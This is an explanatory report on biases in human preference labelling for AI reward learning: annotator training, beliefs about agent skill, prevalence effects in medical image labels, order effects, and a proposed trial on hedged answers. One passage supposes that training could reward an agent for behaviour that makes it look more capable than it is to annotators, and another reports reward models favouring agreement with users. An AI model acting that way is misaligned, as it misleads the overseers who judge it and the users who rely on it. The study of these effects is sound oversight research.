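In practice, developers would have to teach annotators a rule using examples with known rewards and hope that they apply it elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a modest version of this. They trained people in the driving game as before, then taught them a second game in which a spaceship travels to Earth. It looked different and used different point values. Ordinary moves subtracted five points, asteroid fields subtracted 15, and a gold nugget added three. Participants then compared clips from the new game.

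People who had learned partial return carried the rule over, matching it 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Those who had learned regret matched the regret rule about as often as the control group did. The researchers suspect that learning the regret rule and then a second game tired people.

Their evidence comes from a survey after the labelling. On a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), people in the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They also rated their ability to work out the statistic lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither appeared in the original training experiment, where both rules had changed people's choices. Reluctance is an unlikely explanation, because people in the regret group agreed with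 their rule more (6.6 out of 7) than people in the partial-return group did with theirs (4.8).

The survey supports difficulty as an explanation better than fatigue. A score of 2.4 is close to "very easy", and it was compared with the other trained group's score, not with that of untrained people. Regret also takes much more work to apply than partial return. For a three-move clip, partial return only requires adding three numbers, whereas regret requires finding the best route from where the clip ends, on an unfamiliar map with unfamiliar costs. People could make mistakes in finding that route even if they weren't tired.

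Training may also have had little room to improve people's answers, because untrained people already matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time in the new game. Even in the original game, people who had just trained in it reached only 75.4%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since people lean towards it anyway, but did not test this.

The result for partial return is encouraging, but the two games were similar. Both used grids, point values and a destination, and the researchers taught everyone the new values before the labelling began. The procedure also had people choose by the "score so far", which reminded them of the rule at every comparison. Applying a rule from a street game to a space game under these conditions is much easier than applying a lesson about hedges from questions about capital cities to career advice, which has no set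 point values.

The learned reward improved for both trained groups in the new game, although the regret group followed its rule no better than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count this as evidence that training can improve the reward in a different setting. However, if the labels did not follow the rule more closely, something else must explain the improvement, perhaps which mistakes people made or which ten people took part.

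### When the outcome depends on luck

Rewording the question costs almost nothing, whereas training roughly doubled the length of the session. The researchers paid participants $7.50 for the training study and $3.75 for the rewording study, at the same hourly rate. But rewording had weaker effects. Asking about "better decision-making" made no measurable difference to how often people followed the regret rule, perhaps because they were already inclined to follow it. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor understanding or inattention, and stopped at nine per group because they could not find a tenth suitable person for one group in time.

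They repeated the idea in a version of the game with tunnels. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, so a good decision can end badly. This randomness separates regret from a third measure, the change in expected return. That change is the points collected plus the value of the vehicle's final position, minus the value of its starting position. For example, entering a tunnel may be the best move when the goal is far away. If the vehicle comes out even further from the goal, the expected return falls even though the decision has no regret.

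The wording had an unintended effect here. The researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Compared with the control group's choices, this group's choices did not fit the change in expected return significantly better, but they did fit the regret rule significantly better. A group asked to judge the decision-making matched the regret rule 61.2% of the time, slightly less than the control group's 65.9%. The researchers had chosen the questions for the original rewording experiment by voting among themselves on which seemed most likely to work. The tunnel results are a reason to test a question on annotators before relying on it, even if its meaning seems obvious to the people who wrote it.

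### Did the training leave people's preferences alone?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. On this view, an annotator has a stable reward function in mind, and training changes the rule the annotator uses to turn that function into a choice.

This distinction is easier to make in the game because the researchers supplied the reward function. Participants knew that a coin was worth one point, whether or not they cared about coins. An annotator comparing career advice is given no reward function. If, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people often construct their preferences while answering, there may be no earlier preference for the training to preserve. Teaching annotators to focus on immediate outcomes could then help create the preference the developer later measures.

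Even in the game, people did not fully accept the rule they had been taught. After the original training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their rule favoured, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. Many people in the partial-return group were therefore labelling by a rule they thought was often wrong.

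Labels based on partial return could be useful to an algorithm that treats them as records of points collected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining labels that follow different rules. In their example, an algorithm learns from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a poor decision. The danger is that a developer will forget which rule the annotators followed and present their labels as what people want.

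### Why beliefs about the agent matter

The regret formula scores a position by what a perfect driver could do from there. The agent in training is rarely perfect, so an annotator who knows this may reasonably prefer a different route.

Suppose an agent can take a short mountain road, where it earns ten points if the drive goes well but loses 90 if it skids, or a longer road, where it always earns six. On the mountain road, it will average nine points if it skids 1% of the time and zero if it skids 10% of the time. The mountain road is better only if the agent skids less than 4% of the time. Two annotators who value safety and speed identically can therefore choose different roads because they disagree about the agent's skill.

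Dandekar and colleagues build such beliefs into a model of how people choose, and ask which beliefs annotators ought to have. Labels from annotators who assume a perfect agent can teach a clumsy agent to take the mountain road, even though the developer hopes to end up with a perfect one.

Annotators can disagree about hedges because they have different beliefs about how reliable a chatbot is. One who thinks it usually gets capital cities right will find "I think it's Nouakchott" needlessly hesitant, while one who thinks it often gets them wrong will find the hedge a useful warning.

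### How much can a mistaken belief cost?

Dandekar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss in the agent's performance when annotators' beliefs differ from the ideal ones:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here δ is the size of the mismatch in beliefs and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a point earned one step from now is worth 0.9 points now.

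A simplified argument gives a limit of the same form. Suppose training recovers the annotators' preferences exactly, and acting on their mistaken beliefs loses the agent at most δ at any step. The discounted total loss is then at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ). If δ is 0.05, the limit is 0.5 when γ is 0.9 and 5 when γ is 0.99. Small mistakes can therefore add up to a large loss in tasks where the distant future matters.

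Both assumptions are hard to meet. A real project has a limited number of labels, some of them accidental. Because δ must cover every situation, a single bad misjudgement is enough to raise the upper limit on the loss. If annotators judge an agent's driving correctly on dry roads but greatly overrate it on ice, the icy roads determine δ, even if the agent rarely drives on them. Correcting annotators' beliefs lowers the limit, but the actual agent may improve a lot or not at all.

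The researchers also ran simulations in which they varied how erratically the agent acted. As the theory predicts, labels that assumed a perfect agent often led to worse performance, but not when the agent's noise level was 0.1. One possible reason is that an agent with little noise is close to perfect, so assuming perfection does little harm and other influences can outweigh it. The simulations therefore support paying attention to beliefs about the agent, but they do not show that a more accurate belief helps in every case.

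### Priming with driving videos

To test whether real people's beliefs affect their labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for an experiment with driving videos. They primed one group to see the agent as a safe driver and another to see it as unsafe, and compared both with a control group. They analysed 46 people per group and kept only high-confidence answers.

The preferences of the two primed groups differed significantly (p = 0.015), with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the probability that they score lower. If there are no ties, a value of 0.31 means that the member of the higher-scoring group has the higher score 65.5% of the time. The shift is noticeable, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

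Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the safe priming changed people's preferences, the unsafe priming did, or both did a little. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because with 46 people per group, a difference needs a Cliff's delta of roughly 0.24 to reach significance. If the two kinds of priming each moved preferences by half of the total difference, in opposite directions, neither effect would have been large enough to detect. The main result is also fairly close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, since a standard correction for three comparisons between groups would raise its p-value from 0.015 to 0.045.

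The researchers' decision to keep only confident answers is a more serious concern. The 138 people in the analysis were just over half of those recruited. Priming can change confidence, since a person who has just watched an agent drive well may feel surer about what it will do next. The selection may therefore have left different kinds of people in the two groups, even if the original groups were alike. A labelling project would also usually keep uncertain answers, and priming may affect those differently.

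The experiment supports the claim that changing people's beliefs about an agent can change their preferences about its behaviour. It provides less evidence about whether the changed preferences were better. For that, Dandekar and colleagues rely on their theorem and simulations, which indicate that labels tend to improve when beliefs come closer to the agent's real ability. By the same reasoning, priming that moves beliefs away from the truth should make labels worse.

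### Calibration or manipulation

Dandekar and colleagues distinguish between calibrating annotators' beliefs, by giving annotators an accurate picture of what the agent can do, and manipulating those beliefs, by giving annotators whatever picture produces the labels the developer wants.

The distinction is sound, but a developer can mislead annotators without lying. If an agent skids on one drive in ten, a developer who shows annotators only ten drives without a skid gives them a false impression, even though the footage is genuine. Annotators who conclude that the agent is safe will recommend the mountain road, where it will average zero points, instead of the longer road, where it could average six. A random sample of drives would be fairer, though one in three samples of ten would contain no skid. Telling annotators the measured skid rate would be more reliable.

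Accurate information also goes out of date. If training reduces the agent's skids from 10% of drives to 1%, the mountain road becomes the better choice, but labels from annotators who learned the old figure still teach the agent to avoid it. Developers who collect labels over several months would need to update the briefing and record which version each annotator saw. It is debatable whether annotators should judge by the agent's present ability or by the ability it will have after training. If they always assume that the agent will skid, it may never learn to drive the mountain road.

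When annotators form their beliefs about an agent's ability by watching it, its behaviour affects their labels both directly and through the impression it makes. Training could therefore reward behaviour that makes the agent look more capable than it is. Independent measurements of its ability would give annotators information that the agent cannot influence as easily.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose leaving annotators' beliefs as they are and accounting for them when interpreting the labels. They are concerned with AI systems whose behaviour is too complex for people to judge correctly, where a briefing might not be enough. For example, if a developer knows that an annotator thinks the agent skids on every tenth drive, the developer need not interpret the annotator's choice of the long road as a dislike of speed.

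This approach avoids manipulating anyone, but it depends on knowing what annotators believe. A cautious annotator who trusts the agent and a bold one who doesn't could both choose the long road, so developers can't infer beliefs from the label alone. They could ask annotators to estimate how often the agent skids before comparing any routes. The answers would show who needs better information and help developers interpret the labels of people who keep their original belief.

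## Changing the labelling task instead of the annotator

Lang and Forré would leave annotators as they are and correct for their beliefs afterwards. Developers can also change the labelling task, such as the practice items, the answer format or the order of the items. These remedies don't require annotators to notice their own biases.

### Why annotators miss rare items

Suppose an annotator checks 100 images of white blood cells for blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The annotator misses 30% of the blasts and wrongly flags 30% of the normal cells. If half the images show blasts, the annotator misses 15 blasts and raises 15 false alarms. If only 20 do, the annotator misses 6 and raises 24 false alarms. In the second case, an annotator who sees the correct answer after each image will notice that most mistakes are false alarms, and may start to say "blast" less often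 and so miss a larger share of the blasts. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, suggest this balancing of errors as an explanation. They tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, and cut the share of blasts from 50% to 20% partway through. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast", the novices more than the professionals. Their ability to tell blasts from normal cells stayed much the same, so this was a criterion shift.

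Extra annotators may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, re-analysed an experiment in which students knew what share of the images showed blasts. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

### Testing remedies on DiagnosUs

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. A third of the images had known answers, which gave participants feedback and determined their place on the leaderboard. The rest needed labels, and 20% of those showed blasts.

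The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the feedback images, and participants gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider.

Balanced feedback (50% blasts) reduced misses but increased false alarms, so it is not an improvement for every purpose. With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed 35 to 40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of normal cells. If 37% and 12% are typical, 1,000 images containing 200 blasts would produce 74 misses and 96 false alarms. If the same people adjusted their threshold until both error rates were equal, each rate would be about 23%, giving 46 misses and 184 false alarms. They would catch 28 more blasts but make 60 more errors overall. This is a good trade if missing a cancer is much worse than taking a second look at a healthy cell. Participants in the 20% groups also had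 a reason to be reluctant to report blasts, because saying "no" when unsure helped them score well on the leaderboard.

The slider made little difference to individuals' error rates, but with 20% feedback it reduced misses when the researchers averaged nine people's answers. Suppose four people think an image is 90% likely to show a blast and five think it is 40% likely. A yes-or-no vote would reject it five to four, but the average probability is 62%.

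Probabilities also allow recalibration, which means correcting answers that are consistently too high or too low. The formula that Epping and colleagues used adjusts the odds of a blast:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{\beta}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here p is the stated probability and q the corrected one. A positive β raises every answer, and α makes answers more or less extreme. With both set to 1, for example, 40% becomes 64%. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers, first for each participant and then for the crowd's average.

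The table shows the results for the groups with 20% feedback.

| Labels | Blasts missed | Normal cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or slider | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average recalibrated | about 9% | about 3% |

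Recalibrating individuals made them miss more blasts, perhaps because an accurate probability for a rare item is often below 50%. Suppose an image has a dark core that is three times as common in blasts as in normal cells. If 20% of images show blasts, the odds of a blast are 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so an annotator who relies on this sign should say 43%, which counts as "no". If nine people each notice a different sign of the same strength, the image is almost certainly a blast, but their average is still 43%. Real annotators share much of their evidence, so the true probability of a blast would be lower, but in the data, roughly three-quarters of images showed blasts when the recalibrated answers averaged between about 29% and 43%.

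Recalibrating the average corrected this. As long as α is positive, the formula moves the threshold but keeps the images in the same order, so it cannot make the crowd better at telling blasts from normal cells. That was the right remedy here because the crowd already ranked the images well. In 1,000 images, the recalibrated average would miss 18 blasts and raise about 24 false alarms, while a yes-or-no vote would miss 56 blasts.

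The researchers also trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true answers. With 20% feedback, classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Those trained on the crowd-recalibrated labels missed the fewest. The classifiers' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so a developer might need to recalibrate the model too.

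The experiment covers a single task with a definite answer, and two of its authors work for Centaur Labs, which owns DiagnosUs. But *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), an earlier study on the same app, also found that the mix of feedback affects later judgements. It collected over 300,000 judgements of skin lesions from 803 people. Participants called more lesions cancerous after a set of images with feedback in which half the lesions were cancerous than after a set in which 20% were. The time between sets, which could be more than a day, made no significant difference.

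*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory remedies for the prevalence effect failed, but brief practice in which targets were common and feedback was full seemed to help. A developer might therefore need balanced feedback only at the start.

Warning annotators may not be enough. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. This still happened when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, or instructed and paid them to stay consistent, though the warnings may have weakened the effect. The study is only indirect evidence about how warnings would work on an app like DiagnosUs, because this shift runs in the opposite direction to the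 prevalence effect and occurs without feedback, and Lyu and colleagues describe it as less consistent.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work

Annotators increasingly check labels that an AI has suggested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,784 people, who each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers wrote these figures themselves to control the errors.

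The researchers randomly varied three factors. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

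The bonus and the first three figures had no meaningful effect. Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong ones (so undercorrection rose) and correct ones (so overcorrection fell). The paper's abstract mentions only the harm, but these participants were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work may have discouraged careless rejections as well as justified ones.

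Participants' attitudes towards AI were more closely related to their performance than any of the three factors were. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured attitudes a week earlier, for only 1,230 of the participants, and could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people might explain the difference.

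The mix of tables also favoured sceptics. Someone who accepted all seven figures would score 43%, and someone who rejected all seven would score 57%. Sceptics could therefore have scored higher partly because they were more willing to reject figures. In a project where the AI is right 95% of the time, the same willingness could lower accuracy.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a figure never creates extra work for the person judging it. They did not test this, and it would not help people who don't know the reporting rules. Participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a misspelled number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules to detect.

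### The pull of the previous item

An annotator's last answer can influence the next one. After two correct statements in a row, a false one may seem overdue, or a poor translation may make the next one look better. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects with a regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold} + \eta$$

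$Y_{i,t}$ is annotator i's score for item t, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is their previous score, Gold is the expert score for the current item, and η is random error. If annotators judge each item on its merits, β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ means scores move towards the previous score, and a negative β₁ means they move away from it. The researchers used the logistic version for yes-or-no labels.

They found both patterns. When annotators judged which of two events happened first, β₁ was −0.567 among those with at least 60% accuracy, so giving one answer reduced the odds of giving it again by about 43%. When annotators rated translations on a 100-point scale, β₁ was positive, but only 0.030 for good annotators and 0.192 for those whose work had failed quality checks. Among good annotators, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last. When annotators gave several emotion ratings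 per headline, the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the less accurate annotators.

Even a small order effect can remain after averaging if every annotator sees the items in the same order. A translation that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a poorly rated one. With 15 annotators per translation, the gap was still 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each annotator, which would turn the shared bias into noise that averages out. This is easy to do and logical, but they did not test it.

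In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler tested a remedy for the influence of early items. Their annotators rated how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5. Starting with very positive reviews lowered later ratings, and starting with very negative ones raised them. The researchers used machine learning to find which opening reviews led to smaller errors, and derived some rules: the first review should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, and the third should be close to neutral.

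Annotators who began with three reviews chosen this way had an average error of 0.47 points on the next 15, compared with 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.58 with no warm-up. These figures exclude the unavoidable error from rounding to whole numbers. The researchers derived the rules from food reviews, but the rules also reduced the error on hotel reviews, from 0.21 to 0.16.

The correct rating was the average from a separate group of annotators who saw the reviews in random order. This is a reasonable standard for errors caused by order, but it cannot reveal a bias that affects everyone regardless of order, such as a tendency to read sarcasm as praise.

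### Costs compared with awareness training

Most of these changes take annotators less time than training. The debiasing game that Morewedge and colleagues tested took about an hour. Recalibration takes no extra annotator time if annotators already give probabilities and label some items with known answers. Three warm-up reviews add 20% to a batch of 15 but 3% to a batch of 100. A separate random order adds almost no time.

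The main drawback of this method is that it needs items with known answers. On DiagnosUs, a third of participants' judgements were of images that already had a label. Balanced feedback also requires many examples of the rare item, which may be hard to find. An awareness reminder needs neither, so a developer can use one where no answer key exists.

Each change also targets a particular cause, so somebody has to diagnose the problem first. A random order will not help with rare items, and balanced feedback will not help annotators who reject too little because rejecting takes effort. Training could teach a habit that works against several biases, but there is limited evidence that general debiasing courses achieve this.

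### Could a redesigned task reduce the penalty on hedges?

None of these experiments involved hedged answers, so the applications below are untested.

The simplest change is to check what annotators could learn from the practice items. If hedged answers are nearly always wrong in the items with feedback, annotators may learn to reject them automatically. Practice in which hedged and confident answers are right equally often would avoid this. But in Zhou and colleagues' exam data, hedged answers were right less often than confident ones, so balanced practice might make annotators too generous towards hedges.

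Recalibration could correct the labels afterwards. Annotators would estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and the developer would compare their estimates with known answers. Suppose that, among answers rated 40% likely to be correct, 60% of the hedged ones and 40% of the direct ones are right. Applying the same correction to all answers would keep their order, so hedged answers would still rank too low. The developer would need a separate correction for hedged answers, while direct answers would need no change. With α at 1, a β of about 0.81 would raise the hedged answers' estimates from 40% to 60%.

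Each choice should also take the same amount of work. If annotators have to write a justification only when they prefer the hedged answer, Beck and colleagues' findings suggest they will choose it less often.

A more thorough change would be to collect judgements of correctness and wording separately, as Coyne advises. Asking two questions about the same text might not be enough, because the annotators who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues still missed many in assertive texts. The developer could instead hide the wording from one group of annotators, who would see only the claim "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" and check it. Another group would see the full answer and how often the model had given the same answer in repeated attempts, then judge whether the hedge was appropriate.

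The developer could then calculate the preference label instead of asking annotators for it. Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed, "It's Nouakchott" comes first, followed by "I think it's Nouakchott", "I think it's Dakar" and "It's Dakar". A dislike of hesitation could not affect this label, because the first group never sees the hedge and the ranking determines which answer is preferred. This method needs at least two judgements per answer, and its fixed rule might not suit every question.

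Separating a claim from its wording is also harder when a text does more than state simple facts. "Early trials suggest that the drug may help" is a different claim from "The drug helps", and an annotator could rightly accept the first and reject the second. Career advice may contain no checkable claim.

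## How to test whether an intervention worked

Questions about capital cities have settled answers, so they are good for testing remedies for the bias against hedged answers. The trial below is a proposal based on the earlier experiments, and all the results in its worked example are invented.

### Pairs that differ only in wording

The researcher collects questions, finds a right and a wrong answer to each, and writes a plain and a hedged version of every answer. For a question about the capital of Mauritania, these could be "It's Nouakchott", "I think it's Nouakchott", "It's Dakar" and "I think it's Dakar". Annotators choose between the two versions of the same answer, so they can't prefer one because its answer is more accurate. They should prefer the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, according to the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed. Half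 the pairs should use wrong answers.

The right answers should come from a reference work, not from other annotators, because a confident tone may sway them, as Hosking and colleagues suspected.

A hedge also makes an answer longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouakchott" has seven more words than "The answer is Nouakchott", so an annotator who likes short replies will choose the plain version even if the doubt doesn't bother them. Some pairs should therefore use padding of the same length, with no expression of doubt, in place of the hedge. If annotators reject the padded version as often as the hedged one, they object to the length.

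In a few pairs, the right answer should be hedged and the wrong one unhedged, and in a few others the reverse, because annotators face such conflicts in their ordinary work. An annotator who has started to favour every hedge will do better on the first kind and worse on the second.

### Four groups of annotators

The researcher randomly assigns each annotator to one of four groups:

- no message
- a neutral message, such as a request to read both replies in full before choosing
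- an awareness reminder of the same length, which states that people tend to mark down answers that admit doubt
- practice with feedback, in which annotators learn after each choice whether the answer was right and how often the model had given it

All four groups label the same 20 warm-up pairs so that the practice group doesn't get more experience with the task than the others. Only the practice group receives feedback on the pairs.

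The neutral message is needed because any message may make people slow down and read more carefully. If the reminder changes choices by 15 percentage points and the neutral message changes them by five, only ten points come from the reminder's content about hedges. The control group in the dialect experiment by Sap and colleagues read no extra instructions, so the experiment did not allow this comparison.

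Researchers should decide before the trial whom to exclude, and should not base exclusions on a test that the intervention could help people pass. The driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues may have used such a test.

### Reading the results

Suppose that annotators who receive no message choose the hedged version in 40% of pairs, whether the answer is right or wrong. The table shows two ways an intervention could change this. The reward gap is the log odds of annotators choosing the hedged version, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For d′ and c, a hit is choosing the hedged version when the answer is wrong, and a false alarm is choosing it when the answer is right.

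| | Hedge chosen, right answers | Hedge chosen, wrong answers | Reward gap, right answers | Reward gap, wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | 40% | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Criterion shift | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Better discrimination | 40% | 70% | −0.41 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

In the second row, annotators choose the hedge more often whether the answer is right or wrong. In the third, they choose it more often only when the answer is wrong, so d′ rises. Their c also falls, because they choose more hedges overall.

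As in the spam example, an unbalanced test could hide the difference between a criterion shift and better discrimination. If 80% of the answers were wrong, the criterion shift alone would raise the share of correct labels from 44% to 56%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the shift leaves the share at 50%, while better discrimination raises it to 65%.

Fein and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to stop reward models from favouring replies that agree with the user. They used only questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint from the user. One model preferred the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but preferred a wrong answer 58% of the time when the user suggested that instead. Their correction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

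The two outcomes in the table would have very different effects on a trained model. Suppose the model starts by hedging half the time, and training follows the idealised formula with λ, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to 0.1. Trained on the original labels, the model would hedge about 2% of its answers. Trained on the labels produced after the criterion shift, it would hedge about 98%, so users would learn nothing from the hedge. Trained on the labels produced after discrimination improved, it would hedge over 99% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones.

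That last result assumes that the reward model can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, and half the answers are wrong, it learns only that annotators chose the hedge 55% of the time overall. The reward gap is then 0.20 for every answer, and the model hedges 88% of them, whether they are right or wrong. Better annotators may therefore achieve little on questions where the reward model can't make that distinction.

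### Correctness is a proxy for confidence

A hedge should reflect how much confidence in the answer is justified, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 55% chance of being right on each. It should hedge all 100 answers. An annotator who chooses the hedged version every time has made no mistakes, but a key based on whether the model's answers were correct will count about 55 of those choices as errors.

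The researcher can reduce this problem by asking the model each question 20 times. Questions that get the same answer at least 19 times go into a "sure" set, and those whose most common answer appears only 8 to 12 times go into an "unsure" set. The researcher then checks how often the answers in each set are right. Annotators need to see these counts to judge the hedge by them.

The two standards still conflict on some answers. If the model wrongly answers "Dakar" 20 times out of 20, a plain statement reflects its apparent confidence but misleads the user. The fairest solution is to report results separately for sure and unsure answers, and for right and wrong ones.

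Annotators' choices also depend on what they know. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania may reasonably be cautious and prefer both "I think it's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Dakar" to the same answers without the hedge. A short geography quiz after the labelling would show which annotators knew the answers, without prompting them to check facts during the trial.

### When annotators guess what the researcher wants

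An annotator who reads that people undervalue hedges can easily guess that the researcher hopes they will choose more hedges, so any change may be a demand effect. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) advises project teams to give annotators clear criteria without mentioning expected outcomes. It also recommends teaching them how bias could arise in the project. An awareness reminder makes it hard to follow both pieces of advice.

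Including right answers in the trial offers some protection against annotators who only want to please the researcher. They will choose the hedged version everywhere, which produces a criterion shift. They would have to work out which answers are wrong to produce the third row of the table. Feedback during practice also shows annotators what the researcher wants, but if hedged and plain versions are correct equally often, annotators can comply only by learning to judge the answers.

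Mixing in unrelated pairs, such as ones about spelling or tone, would make the purpose less obvious. Annotators' pay should not depend on agreeing with the researcher. Workers in the dialect experiment might have thought theirs did. The guide also warns that unrealistic expectations push annotators towards workarounds. A very high pass mark after practice could lead them to adopt a rule such as "choose the hedge for small countries".

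A fifth group could read the opposite message, that people are too easily impressed by modest-sounding answers. If this message makes annotators choose hedged answers less often, by about as much as the reminder makes them choose those answers more often, and does so whether the answers are right or wrong, annotators are probably following whatever hint they receive. At the end, the researcher can ask everyone what they thought the study was about and check whether the effect appears among those who didn't guess correctly.

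### Why thousands of labels may not be enough

The researcher should randomly assign each annotator to one group for the whole study, rather than randomising individual labels. A reminder shown beside only some of an annotator's pairs would probably affect how they judge the others too, because people can't forget it on request.

The labels from one annotator also tend to resemble each other, since someone who dislikes hesitation will dislike it in most pairs. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

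$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

n is the number of labels from each annotator, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if one person's labels are no more alike than different people's and 1 if each person always gives the same label. Dividing the total number of labels by D gives the effective number of independent labels. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.1.

| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | D | Effective labels |
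|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 5.9 | 85 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5.9 | 847 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 5.9 | 1,695 |

Doubling the number of labels from each of 100 people adds only 70 effective labels, whereas doubling the number of people adds 848.

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by giving each annotator a single score, the share of hedged choices for wrong answers minus the share for right answers, and comparing the groups on these scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a trial with 100 annotators per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between two groups. With ten per group, the difference would have to be about 25 points for the same chance of detection.

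Annotators who work together can also give similar labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to clusters of 200 annotators who share working conditions and give one label each. If ρ is 0.1, D is 20.9, and 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. This ρ is illustrative, because researchers haven't measured it for preference labelling.

If a company sends the reminder to one office and not to another, it can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effects of other differences between the offices. Assigning people at random within each office is better, unless they are likely to discuss the reminder. In that case the company should randomise whole offices, and it will need many of them.

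### Testing again later, and on other tasks

A test right after the reminder shows what annotators can do while they remember it. To check whether the effect lasts, the researcher should add new pairs to their ordinary work a month later, without showing the reminder or mentioning the trial. If the company plans to show the reminder on every screen, it should also test annotators with the reminder still in place, because they may have stopped reading it.

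The later test should use different material from the practice. Questions about new countries would show whether annotators had learned more than the practice answers. New hedges, such as "as far as I know", would show whether they had learned only to look for "I think". Questions about medicine or law would show whether they still check claims when doing so is harder.

Career advice usually has no answer key, but the researcher can include a checkable claim in it. Suppose a user asks about leaving a job, and one reply says "You have to give a month's notice" while the other says "You may have to give a month's notice". The first reply is better if the user has quoted a contract that requires a month, but the hedge is justified if the user has said nothing about the contract. The answer key then depends on what the model had reason to know, which also avoids the problem with scoring by correctness.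 This test can't show whether annotators judge the rest of the advice well.

### Changes in the annotators' own state

Annotators may judge differently a month later for reasons unrelated to the reminder. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressing material biases annotators towards replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. They propose an audit to look for signs of this, but no one has tried it yet.

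The first part of the audit uses the labels. If the hypothesis is right, annotators' preferences should drift within a working session, differ between sensitive and neutral topics, and change as people see more distressing prompts. Drift that remains after accounting for new guidelines, new model versions and changes in topic mix would strengthen the hypothesis, while stable preferences would weaken it. Usually only the company holds the necessary records, such as who gave each label and what that person had read earlier.

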